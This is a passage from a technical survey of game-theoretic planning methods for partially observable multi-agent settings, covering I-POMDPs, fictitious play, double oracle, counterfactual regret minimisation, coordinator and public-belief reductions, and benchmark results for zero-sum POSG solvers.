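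An I-POMDP agent can learn how the other agent behaves. Suppose the I-POMDP agent starts by giving equal probability to two models, one in which the other agent always listens and one in which it opens a door every turn. Silence has probability 0.9 under the first model and 0.05 under the second. After a silent first turn, the probability that the other agent always listens rises to $0.9/(0.9+0.05)$, or about 0.95.

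Infinitely nested beliefs cannot be computed exactly, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the nesting. A level-0 agent solves an ordinary POMDP, treating other agents as noise. A level-1 agent solves the POMDPs of the possible level-0 agents, uses the results to predict their actions, and then solves its own. With at most $M$ models at each level, an agent at level $l$ solves on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the computation needed for belief updates by tracking random samples of states and models at every level, but this does not reduce the number of policies to compare. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) criticises another approximation because its beliefs grow exponentially with the number of steps the other agent plans ahead.

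The limit on nesting can also make an agent easy to beat, as a game called matching pennies shows. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't, and the mismatcher gets the opposite. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 1/2. Now suppose a level-1 matcher believes that the mismatcher shows heads 60% of the time:

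- The level-1 matcher shows heads.
- A level-2 mismatcher expects this and shows tails.
- A level-3 matcher expects that and shows tails.
- A level-4 mismatcher shows heads.

Each player beats an opponent one level below and loses every time to an opponent one level above. Adding levels never leads to the equilibrium, because the best action at each level is deterministic. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that an agent may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

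If the level-1 matcher expects heads exactly half the time, it is indifferent between its two actions. An I-POMDP predicts that a rational agent with several equally good actions will choose each with equal probability. Each level therefore predicts heads and tails with equal probability, which happens to be the equilibrium in this game. The same rule would make wrong predictions in Kuhn poker, where equilibrium play needs probabilities such as 1/3.

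### Starting beliefs that include the true opponent

An agent that models its opponents needs a *prior*, a starting probability for each model. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so an agent whose prior excludes its true opponent may never learn to predict it.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, study a game repeated forever in which players know their own payoffs, see each other's actions and always choose a best response to their current beliefs. They prove that if each player's prior gives positive probability, however small, to the policies the others are really using, the players learn to predict each other and eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium. This condition on the priors is known as a *grain of truth*.

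*On the Difficulty of Achieving Equilibrium in Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2006) extends the result to POSGs. The agents' initial beliefs must be compatible with the truth, meaning that no agent gives probability zero to anything that can happen in actual play. The agents' behaviour then converges to a *subjective equilibrium*, in which each agent plays a best response to its beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict what it will observe. The agents get within any given distance of such an equilibrium in finite time.

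A subjective equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium, because beliefs about events that never happen can stay wrong. A driver who wrongly believes a side road is closed will never take it, and so never find out it is open.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz also had difficulty finding natural starting beliefs that satisfy their condition. They take this as a reason to doubt that equilibrium is the right solution concept for POSGs. But it is equally a problem for I-POMDPs, because an agent without suitable starting beliefs has no guarantee of learning to predict its opponent.

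Matching pennies illustrates why such beliefs are hard to find. Suppose each player believes the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and estimates that probability from past play. One side will almost always look slightly better, and a player who maximises its expected payoff will then show that side with certainty. So neither player is tossing a coin with a fixed bias, and neither player's prior includes the other's true behaviour. The economist John Nachbar argued that any plausible family of beliefs has the same problem in games like this.

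*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2012) goes further and allows any beliefs and any learning rule. In its version of the game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range before play starts, so neither player knows exactly how much the other values each outcome. A rational player randomises only if both sides are exactly equally good given its prediction. At each point in the game, only finitely many predictions are possible, so the probability that the payoffs balance exactly is zero. Both players therefore choose a side for certain. If both also predicted well, the player about to lose would switch, which would make the other's prediction wrong. The paper proves that, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict, even if the players plan far ahead.

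*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless constructs a large class of policies with a grain of truth. The class includes every computable policy, as well as best responses to beliefs about the class itself. The construction uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle. It may answer at random when the two possible answers are exactly balanced. In repeated games, players converge to approximate Nash equilibria if they share the oracle and consider every policy in the class possible. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads about half the time.

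This does not contradict Foster and Young, whose argument requires payoffs that can be any real number in a range. Wyeth and colleagues do not allow such payoffs, and their oracle can make the two sides exactly equal in value. A computer can approximate some reflective oracles with increasing accuracy, but it cannot determine how close the approximation is. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. Their result shows that consistent beliefs exist, but it does not give an I-POMDP agent a practical way to choose a prior.

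### Combining many best responses

Becker and Sunberg object that POMDP-based methods cannot find mixed equilibria. This is true of a single run of a deterministic solver, but an algorithm can run such a solver many times and combine the results into a mixed policy.

The oldest algorithm of this kind is *fictitious play*. In every round, each player chooses a best response to the opponent's average play so far. In the example below, both players start with heads, and an indifferent player repeats its last action.

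| Round | Matcher shows | Mismatcher shows | Matcher's share of heads so far | Mismatcher's share of heads so far | Exploitability of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | heads | tails | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | heads | tails | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | tails | tails | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In round 4, for instance, the mismatcher has mostly shown tails, so the matcher switches to tails. The matcher has shown only heads, so the mismatcher stays with tails. Exploitability sometimes rises, but falls to 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. Every action in the table is a deterministic best response, yet the averages approach the mixed equilibrium.

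The same procedure works in a game with many steps. In every round, a POMDP solver computes each player's best response to the opponent's average policy, which is a mixed policy that picks one of the opponent's past best responses at random.

A program that stores this average as a behavioural policy has to use conditional probabilities, as in Kuhn's theorem, because simply averaging the action probabilities at each information set can give a different policy. Zhu and Lin prove that averaging at each state can also change the players' payoffs when policies have limited memory.

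According to *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025), Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages in fictitious play converge to a Nash equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, and Shapley later found that this fails in other games. Even in matching pennies, only the averages converge. Foster and Young point out that the players may never play an equilibrium policy or learn to predict each other. A program that uses fictitious play must therefore return the average rather than the last best response.

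*Double oracle* combines best responses more efficiently. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, which studies a robot that plans a path while an adversary chooses where to put sensors. Each player has a short list of deterministic policies. The algorithm finds an equilibrium of the small game in which the players may use only their lists, then computes each player's best response among all its policies. It adds any new best responses to the lists and repeats. When neither player can gain by leaving its list, the equilibrium of the small game is also an equilibrium of the full game.

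In matching pennies, starting with only heads on both lists, this takes three rounds:

| Round | Matcher's list | Mismatcher's list | Equilibrium of the small game | Added to the lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | both show heads | tails for the mismatcher |
| 2 | heads | heads, tails | matcher shows heads, mismatcher shows tails | tails for the matcher |
| 3 | heads, tails | heads, tails | both show heads with probability 1/2 | nothing |

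The best-response solver returns only heads or tails, and the probabilities come from solving the small game. *Optimal Mixed Strategies for Cost-Adversarial Planning Games* (2022) applies this division of labour by running an ordinary single-agent planner inside double oracle. This finds the best randomised plan against an adversary who controls the costs of actions, with a security patrol as one example. A roboticist can therefore reuse a single-agent solver unchanged, though one could argue that such a method is no longer "POMDP-based".

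Double oracle finds an exact equilibrium after finitely many rounds, often long before it has listed every policy. But in the worst case, it needs exponentially many rounds in a POSG, no matter how it breaks ties.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Fictitious play and double oracle compute a full best response for each player in every round. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which instead makes a smaller change at every information set. A player's *regret* for an action is how much more it would have earned by always taking that action than by acting as it did.

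CFR starts with any behavioural policies, usually uniformly random ones, and repeats the following steps. For each information set $I$ of player $i$, it first computes the value of every action $a$:

$$v_i(I,a) = \sum_{h \in I} \rho_{-i}(h)\,u_i(h,a)$$

The sum runs over the positions $h$ in the information set. $u_i(h,a)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff if it takes action $a$ at $h$ and everyone then follows the current policies. The weight $\rho_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that chance and the other players make the choices that lead to $h$. The regret is called "counterfactual" because this weight leaves out the probability of player $i$'s own choices, as if player $i$ were trying to reach $h$.

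CFR then adds to each action's regret the difference between that action's value and the average value under the current policy:

$$R(I,a) \leftarrow R(I,a) + v_i(I,a) - \sum_{b}\pi^i(b \mid I)\,v_i(I,b)$$

In the next iteration, the player chooses actions with probability proportional to their positive regrets. Actions with negative regret get probability zero, unless no action has positive regret, in which case all are equally likely.

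For an example, take player 1 in Kuhn poker, who holds the queen, has checked and now faces a bet. Suppose player 2 always bets with the king and currently bluffs with the jack half the time. Each deal has probability 1/6, so the weights are 1/12 for the jack and 1/6 for the king. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, while folding always loses 1:

$$v(\text{call}) = \tfrac{1}{12}(2) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-2) = -\tfrac{1}{6}, \qquad v(\text{fold}) = \tfrac{1}{12}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-1) = -\tfrac{1}{4}$$

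If player 1 currently calls half the time, the average value is −5/24. The regret for calling becomes 1/24 and the regret for folding −1/24, so player 1 calls every time in the next iteration.

Suppose player 2 has stopped bluffing by then. The jack's weight is now 0, so calling is worth −1/3 and folding −1/6. Player 1 always called, so the average value is −1/3. The regret for calling stays at 1/24, and the regret for folding rises by 1/6 to 3/24. Player 1 therefore calls with probability 1/4 in the third iteration.

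A POMDP solver would have started with player 1's belief. Dividing the first pair of weights by their sum gives a belief of 1/3 in the jack and 2/3 in the king. CFR uses the weights without this division. They contain the same information, but they are computed from player 2's current policy and change whenever it does, so CFR doesn't need a belief before the policies are known. If the other players' policies prevent the game from reaching an information set, all the weights there are zero. The belief would then be undefined, but the regrets stay the same.

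Because the weights leave out player 1's own choices, CFR also learns how to play in situations that player 1's current strategy never reaches. If player 1 currently always bets with the queen, it never faces a bet after checking. CFR still learns how to respond to that bet, and player 1 needs to know the response to decide whether checking would be better.

As in fictitious play, it is the average policy that approaches an equilibrium. At each information set, CFR averages the action probabilities over all iterations, weighting each iteration by the probability that its policy chooses the player's own actions leading to that set. Playing this average is equivalent to drawing one iteration at random before the game and following its policy throughout.

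Some applications do need explicit beliefs, including at information sets that players never reach in equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium can include poor choices at those information sets, but in a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* every player acts optimally at every information set given its beliefs. To find a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, modify CFR so that it updates beliefs along with the policies and uses those beliefs to calculate regret.

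### Guarantees that need a zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret leads directly to low exploitability. Suppose the players have used a sequence of policies for $T$ iterations, and player 1 has earned a total of $G$, which player 2 has lost. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be their total regrets, how much more each would have earned with the best single policy. A best responder to player 2's average policy earns $B_1 = (G+R_1)/T$ per game, and a best responder to player 1's earns $B_2 = (-G+R_2)/T$. The exploitability of the average policies is therefore

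$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2} = \frac{R_1+R_2}{2T}$$

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's total regret stays low if the counterfactual regrets at every information set stay low. In CFR, total regret grows no faster than the square root of $T$, so exploitability approaches zero.

The argument works because $G$ cancels, but $G$ does not cancel in a general-sum game. Suppose the couple choosing between opera and football go to the opera together in odd weeks and to football together in even weeks. Each earns 1.5 a week on average. Either would earn only 1 by always going to their own favourite event, so neither has any regret. But if they independently follow their average policies, which choose each event half the time, they miss each other half the time and each earn 0.75. Either could raise their own average to 1 by always choosing their favourite event, so the average policies are not a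 Nash equilibrium.

The couple has a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single policy. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* credits Hart and Mas-Colell with proving that no-regret players always approach such an equilibrium in repeated games. Players may need to coordinate to play one, and the couple uses the calendar to do this.

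| Method | Guarantee that does not need a zero-sum game | Additional guarantee in two-player zero-sum games |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response POMDP | Earns the most possible against fixed, known policies | None |
| I-POMDP | Subjective equilibrium in the limit, if all starting beliefs are compatible with the truth | None |
| Fictitious play | If the average policies converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium | The averages approach equilibrium in every game |
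| Double oracle | Ends at a Nash equilibrium if it can solve the small games | One linear program solves each small game |
| CFR | Joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium | The average policies approach a Nash equilibrium |

Researchers also use these algorithms in games where they aren't guaranteed to be correct. Konicki and colleagues prove that their version of CFR is correct for two-player zero-sum games, but also report good results in two kinds of general-sum game. Becker and Sunberg combine CFR with a method from POMDP solvers that represents the distribution over hidden states by a limited number of samples, which lets them plan in continuous spaces. They prove that an equilibrium of the sampled game is likely to be close to an equilibrium of the true game. The proof covers general-sum games, but the CFR algorithm they use to find the equilibrium applies only to zero-sum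 games.

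## Reductions that rewrite a game as a problem for one planner

Fictitious play, double oracle and CFR keep a separate policy for each player and improve them over many rounds. One can instead rewrite the game as a problem for a single planner who chooses every player's policy. In common-payoff games this reduction is exact, and the result is a POMDP. In zero-sum games it gives the correct value of the game, but the resulting policies can be easy to exploit.

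### A coordinator who knows only what everyone knows

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) splits what the players know into common information, which all of them have, and private information, and introduces a coordinator that has only the common information. A good action may depend on private information, so the coordinator gives each player a *prescription* instead of an action. A prescription is a rule that assigns an action to each possible value of the player's private information. Each player then takes the action that its prescription assigns to the private information it actually has.

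The coordinator faces a POMDP:

1. The hidden state consists of the state of the world and every player's private information.
2. An action is a set of prescriptions, one for each player.
3. An observation is whatever new information becomes common after the players act.
4. The reward is the one the players share.

The coordinator's belief about this hidden state is called the *public belief state*. The coordinator can always compute this belief because it chose every prescription.

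The players don't need an actual coordinator. They all have the common information, so each can compute the coordinator's prescriptions alone, and their results will match as long as they agree on how to break ties. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every joint policy in the game corresponds to a coordinator's policy with the same expected reward, and vice versa. An optimal policy for the POMDP therefore gives an optimal joint policy for the game.

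In the coin game where backward induction failed, two players earn 2 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. If the coordinator prescribes heads to the first player, it then assigns probability 1 to heads, so it prescribes heads to the second player too and the pair earns 2. If it starts with tails, the pair earns 1. The coordinator compares the two payoffs and chooses heads.

Prescriptions matter more when a player has private information. In the valve example, only the first worker can see whether the valve is faulty, which has probability 0.1. Suppose that the second worker, after hearing the bell or silence, either shuts down the plant or carries on. The workers earn 1 for a shutdown if the valve is faulty, 1 for carrying on if it is fine, and 0 otherwise. The coordinator can choose among four prescriptions for the first worker:

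| First worker's prescription | Belief in a fault after the bell | Belief in a fault after silence | Best expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring only if the valve is faulty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ring only if the valve is fine | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always ring | 0.1 | Silence cannot happen | 0.9 |
| Never ring | The bell cannot happen | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each row has a definite belief and best reply. The first two rows tie, so the workers have to agree in advance on what the bell means.

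Common information also shrinks the search. In an example from Nayyar and colleagues, two players see the same common bit (0 or 1), and each also sees a private bit and chooses between two actions. Each player has 16 deterministic policies, so there are 256 pairs. The coordinator can solve a separate problem for each value of the common bit, with 16 pairs of prescriptions in each, so it evaluates only 32 pairs.

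Nayyar and colleagues contrast this method with repeatedly improving one player's policy while the others stay fixed. Improving one policy at a time can get stuck at a poor equilibrium, such as the one where the two robots both go downstairs even though they would earn more upstairs. The coordinator changes both policies together, so it sends both robots upstairs.

### A robot that does not know its goal

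*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this reduction to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. In its game, a human and a robot both earn the human's reward, but only the human knows the parameter $\theta$ that determines it. Both see the state and each other's actions, so $\theta$ is the only private information. With $|S|$ states and $|\Theta|$ possible parameters, the coordinator's POMDP has just $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ hidden states. At least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state, the robot's belief about $\theta$ and, for the human, $\theta$ itself.

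In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 are equally likely at first, and the human's is 0.52. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips will make 90 more, for a total of $92 \times 0.52$, or about 47.8. If the human makes one of each, the robot can infer that $\theta$ is near 0.5 and make 50 of each, for a total of 51. In the best pair of policies, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. The human therefore gives up a little immediate reward to teach the robot about $\theta$, and a robot that assumes the human is acting alone will misinterpret that choice.

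The reduction keeps the number of states small but not the number of actions, because the coordinator has to choose what the human would do for every possible $\theta$. With three human actions, three robot actions and ten values of $\theta$, it has $3^{10} \times 3 = 177{,}147$ options at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) concludes that exact POMDP algorithms can handle only very small games of this kind, and points out that the robot's policy is optimal only if the human always picks the optimal action.

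### Occupancy states

If the players have no common information, the coordinator observes nothing during play. It can still calculate a distribution over hidden states and joint histories from the rules it has chosen. This distribution is called the *occupancy state*.

Garrido-Merchán writes one out for the two rescuers, whose victim is behind the left or right door and whose private signals are each correct with probability 0.8. Before they act, the probabilities are:

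| Victim's door | Both signals correct | Only the first correct | Only the second correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Right | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The planner has to track all eight numbers together, because each rescuer's action depends on its own signal.

The current occupancy state and the players' next rules fully determine the next occupancy state. Chance still affects the rescuers, but its effects are already part of the distribution. The planner therefore looks for the best sequence of rules in a deterministic problem. Garrido-Merchán credits Dibangoye and colleagues with proving that this problem has the same optimal value as the original game and that its solutions give optimal joint policies.

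The reduction is exact, but the resulting problem can be very large, as the complexity results for common-payoff games suggest. The rescuers have only 16 pairs of prescriptions. With three players, each with eight possible pieces of private information and four actions, each player has 65,536 prescriptions, and the planner chooses among about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ combinations at a single step.

### A card game with a referee

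*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to two-player zero-sum games. Its example is a card game in which each player privately receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a second version, a referee looks at the cards and the players do not. On its turn, a player announces how likely it would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card. The referee then draws an action using the probabilities for the card the player really has. Everyone hears the announcement and sees the action, and can therefore use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of both players' cards.

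Nothing is private in the second version. Its positions are public belief states, and each of its actions is a rule that gives action probabilities for every private history. Garrido-Merchán gives an example from Kuhn poker in which player 1 always checks with the jack or queen and checks with the king two times in three. After a check, an observer who has seen no cards should assign probability 3/8 to player 1 having the jack, 3/8 to the queen and 1/4 to the king.

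This *public belief game* resembles chess because players take turns and see everything. Every public belief state has a definite value, so a solver can again work backward or search a few moves ahead. Brown and colleagues' program ReBeL does this, using a neural network to estimate the values.

Brown and colleagues call the two versions of the card game "strategically identical", assuming that everyone knows all the players' policies. They also show that a program's play can be exploitable because real opponents do not announce their policies.

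### Why always choosing paper can look optimal

Their example is rock-paper-scissors with doubled payoffs whenever someone plays scissors. The table shows what player 1 wins:

| | Player 2: rock | Player 2: paper | Player 2: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Player 1: paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Player 1: scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

At the only equilibrium, both players choose rock with probability 0.4, paper with 0.4 and scissors with 0.2. Against that mixture, rock earns $-0.4 + 2(0.2) = 0$, and paper and scissors also earn 0.

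In the public belief game, player 1 announces its probabilities first. If it announces 1/3 for each move, player 2 can win 1/3 on average by always choosing rock. Player 1 therefore announces 0.4 for rock, 0.4 for paper and 0.2 for scissors, the only probabilities that guarantee it an average of 0. Player 2 then averages 0 whatever it does, so always choosing paper is a best response. This is an equilibrium because player 2 would hear any other announcement and adjust, so player 1 cannot gain by changing its probabilities.

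In the original game, player 2 hears no announcement. If it always chooses paper, player 1 can switch to scissors and win 2 every time, the largest possible win. Sokota and colleagues call this the *non-correspondence problem* and prove that an equilibrium of the public belief game can correspond to policies that are maximally exploitable in the original game. The value is correct in both games, but player 2's policy is safe only if player 1 must announce its probabilities first.

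The cause is the same kind of tie that was a problem for POMDP solvers in Kuhn poker. Such ties are harmless in a common-payoff game because no opponent gains when a tie is broken badly.

Rounding errors do not reliably help. If a solver gives player 1's probabilities as 0.4001, 0.3999 and 0.2, paper earns player 2 an average of 0.0001 and is still a best response. If each player makes only one decision, one could get a safe policy for each by solving the game twice, with a different player announcing first each time. In a game with several rounds, though, both players sometimes choose after hearing an announcement, so both policies can be unsafe.

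ReBeL avoids the problem by picking one of its search's CFR iterations at random during play and continuing as if both players had used that iteration's policies. It picks at random because only the average policy over the iterations approaches an equilibrium. It may then choose rock with certainty, which is safe as long as it does so about 40% of the time over all the random picks. Brown and colleagues prove that the resulting play approaches an equilibrium as the value estimates become more accurate and the number of iterations grows. Sokota and colleagues object that such a program cannot replan partway through a section of the game it has already searched, and that it must use the same number of iterations in play as in training.

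### Making the equilibrium unique

Sokota and colleagues instead change the players' objective so that ties disappear. Each player gets a small bonus for randomising, equal to a positive number $\alpha$ times the *entropy* of its action probabilities:

$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

Entropy is 0 for a certain choice and about 1.10 for three equally likely actions. Player 1 now maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{player 1's reward} + \alpha \sum_{t \in D_1} H(p_t) - \alpha \sum_{t \in D_2} H(p_t)\Big]$$

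and player 2 minimises it. $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the sets of times at which each player acts, and $p_t$ is the action probabilities used at time $t$. This is called a *regularised* objective. Perolat and colleagues proved that it has exactly one equilibrium from every public belief state, for any positive $\alpha$.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the equilibrium probabilities in the rock-paper-scissors game are about 0.413, 0.386 and 0.201. If player 1 announces these, player 2 earns 0.010 by always choosing paper, but earns 0 from the game plus a bonus of 0.106 by using the same probabilities. Copying player 1 is the only best response, so always choosing paper is no longer optimal for player 2.

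The uniqueness argument also applies to longer games. With the bonuses, the original game has only one equilibrium, and Player 1's first announcement must belong to it. The part of the game that starts from the resulting public belief state also has only one equilibrium, so later choices must continue the same equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues use this argument to prove that, with the bonuses, every equilibrium of the public belief game corresponds to the equilibrium of the original game.

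The bonuses make the answer slightly wrong for the game without them:

| Size of the bonus, $\alpha$ | Rock | Paper | Scissors | What a best responder wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.427 | 0.306 | 0.267 | 0.228 |
| 0.1 | 0.413 | 0.386 | 0.201 | 0.017 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

Sokota and colleagues prove that exploitability is at most $\alpha T \log m$ for a game with $T$ moves and at most $m$ actions per move. With $\alpha = 0.1$, two moves and three actions, the bound is 0.22, much larger than the actual loss of 0.017. In their test on this game, gradually lowering $\alpha$ brought exploitability to zero, while a solver without bonuses remained highly exploitable.

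### Games in which one player sees everything

Some zero-sum games need only an ordinary belief about the state. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which player 1 has a partial view, while player 2 sees the state and everything player 1 has done and observed. Player 2 knows everything except what player 1 is about to do.

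These games avoid the nested beliefs of interactive POMDPs, because player 2 knows the state and can work out player 1's belief. Suppose player 1 follows a policy $\sigma$. From each state $s$, it can then count on some total reward $g_\sigma(s)$, however player 2 replies. Since player 2 always knows the state, the value of a belief $b$ is

$$V(b) = \max_\sigma \sum_s b(s)\,g_\sigma(s)$$

For a fixed policy, the sum is linear in the belief, as in a POMDP. The value is therefore a maximum of linear functions, and POMDP algorithms that rely on this shape can also be used here.

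Horák and colleagues adapt *heuristic search value iteration* (HSVI), a POMDP algorithm that keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of every belief. The lower bound is the largest of a set of linear functions. The upper bound comes from a set of beliefs with known bounds, and *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) describes how to interpolate between them. HSVI repeatedly follows possible play to beliefs where the bounds are far apart and tightens them there. Each update picks the best action in a POMDP, but solves a small zero-sum game in the adapted version because both players act at once.

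Player 1's belief still depends on how player 2 plays, so the values alone do not give player 1 a safe policy. Horák and colleagues add a separate procedure that chooses player 1's actions during play, and prove that it earns at least the equilibrium value minus a chosen error $\varepsilon$. Their program solved games with up to 4,500 states and 120,000 transitions. An earlier algorithm, in *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016), needed only the pursuers' positions and their belief about the evader's position.

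Assuming that one player sees everything is useful in security because a defender rarely knows what an attacker has found out. A policy that is safe against an attacker who knows everything gives the same guarantee against one who knows less.

### When a reduction keeps the equilibria

A planner can also use occupancy states when both players in a zero-sum game have private information. In *HSVI for zs-POSGs using Concavity, Convexity and Lipschitz Properties*, Delage, Buffet and Dibangoye (2021) define an *occupancy Markov game*, in which both players know the current occupancy state and choose rules for the next step. They state that this game has the same equilibrium value and equilibrium strategies as the original.

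Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, disagree about the strategies. They call a reduction *lossless* if it meets three criteria:

- *Value preservation:* every joint policy has the same expected reward in both games.
- *Equilibrium correspondence:* every equilibrium of the new game gives an equilibrium of the original, and the reverse.
- *Information structure:* the new game neither gives the players extra information nor hides distinctions that matter to their choices.

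By their account, occupancy Markov games fail the second criterion because the players choose their rules using an occupancy state that neither can observe in the original game. In rock-paper-scissors where player 1 moves first, the occupancy state before player 2's move is player 1's mixture of rock, paper and scissors. If player 2 knows this mixture, player 2 can always choose paper and still be in equilibrium.

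The original game and the rewritten one have the same equilibria if each player fixes its rules for all steps in advance, without looking at the occupancy state, because the payoffs are then the same. But a solver that works backward lets later rules depend on the occupancy state, and therefore on the opponent's earlier rules. This adds equilibria that the original game does not have. Solvers can still return safe policies if they keep extra records. Delage, Buffet and colleagues did this in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2022), and Sokota and colleagues credit them with recovering an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

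Garrido-Merchán's claim about public belief games needs a similar correction. He counts a reduction as exact only if it preserves both values and solutions, and says the public belief game qualifies, provided that everyone knows all the policies. Rock-paper-scissors is a counterexample. If player 1 knew that player 2 would always choose paper, it would choose scissors. In the public belief game it cannot exploit this knowledge, because player 2 chooses after hearing player 1's probabilities. The reduction preserves the game's value, but not all equilibria of the public belief game map back to equilibria of the original. The coordinator's POMDP meets the standard for common-payoff games if "solutions" means optimal joint policies. It leaves out poor equilibria, such as both robots going downstairs, but a solver doesn't need to find those.

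Escudie and colleagues also say that the regularised game is not lossless, and that its solutions may be highly exploitable and need not recover an exact equilibrium. They are right that a fixed positive $\alpha$ generally gives an inexact answer. But the bound that Sokota and colleagues prove applies to exploitability in the original game, so choosing a small enough $\alpha$ can make the error as small as desired.

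#### A set of possibilities for each player

Escudie and colleagues propose giving each player its own state, called an *occupancy set*. It contains every occupancy state consistent with the player's own rules so far, whatever rules the opponent has used. A player can compute this set without knowing anything about the opponent's policy. Only the true occupancy state belongs to both players' sets.

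In rock-paper-scissors, player 2 has not yet used any rules when its turn comes, so its set contains every mixture for player 1. Player 2 chooses the rule with the best worst case over that set. Always choosing paper can lose 2, while playing the three moves with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 never loses on average. This choice leaves only the equilibrium policy, without any bonus for randomising. Escudie and colleagues prove that the construction meets all three criteria in every two-player zero-sum POSG with a finite horizon.

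Planning directly with sets of distributions would be very hard. Escudie and colleagues therefore compute values for individual occupancy states and use the sets to define which policies are safe. They prove that a player's set has the same value as the worst occupancy state in it, counting rewards already received, and that similar occupancy states have similar values. This lets them use *point-based value iteration* (PBVI), a POMDP algorithm that updates values only at a sample of points. The exploitability of the result approaches zero as the sample becomes denser, although this guarantee can fail if the program uses both of the paper's methods for discarding stored data to save time.

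### How far the solvers have come

Escudie and colleagues tested three versions of PBVI on small benchmark games, several of which were common-payoff games that they made competitive by reversing player 2's reward. Exploitability here is the gap between the value of the game and what player 1's policy guarantees. It was between 0.00 and 0.03 in a competitive tiger problem with four steps. HSVI reached the two-hour time limit on this game, and CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, ran out of memory.

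The results were worse in some pursuit games. On a two-by-two grid with four steps, the three versions had exploitabilities of 37, 48 and 1, and their estimates of the game's value ranged from −22 to −28. With ten steps, Escudie and colleagues report values for the other benchmark games but no exploitability for PBVI, because measuring it took too much computation.

The main obstacle is that each action in the reduced game is a decision rule. A player with two actions and two observations has 256 possible histories after four steps, and therefore $2^{256}$ deterministic rules for its next action. A straightforward update would have to solve a matrix game with a row or column for each rule. PBVI avoids listing the rules by storing a limited set of linear functions that represent the opponent's best replies, but each update still requires solving a large linear program.

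*An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) splits each update into two smaller steps, in which the planner chooses player 1's rule and then player 2's. The players still act at the same time in the actual game, and the program still uses occupancy sets to extract safe policies, so the reduction remains lossless. The time for an update grows polynomially with the amount of stored data, which can itself become large.

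| Game | Steps | PBVI from 2025: time and exploitability | Sequential PBVI: time and exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Tiger | 10 | 7,648 s, 0.05 | 287 s, 0.02 |
| Recycling | 3 | 5 s, 0.00 | 27 s, 0.00 |
| Recycling | 10 | 23,798 s, 0.05 | 1,616 s, 0.00 |
| Competitive Tiger | 7 | 1,685 s, 0.06 | 450 s, 0.08 |

The sequential method is much faster on long games but can be slower on short ones. The paper describes the method's exploitability as lower or equal on all the benchmarks, but its results show slightly higher exploitability on Competitive Tiger with four, five and seven steps.

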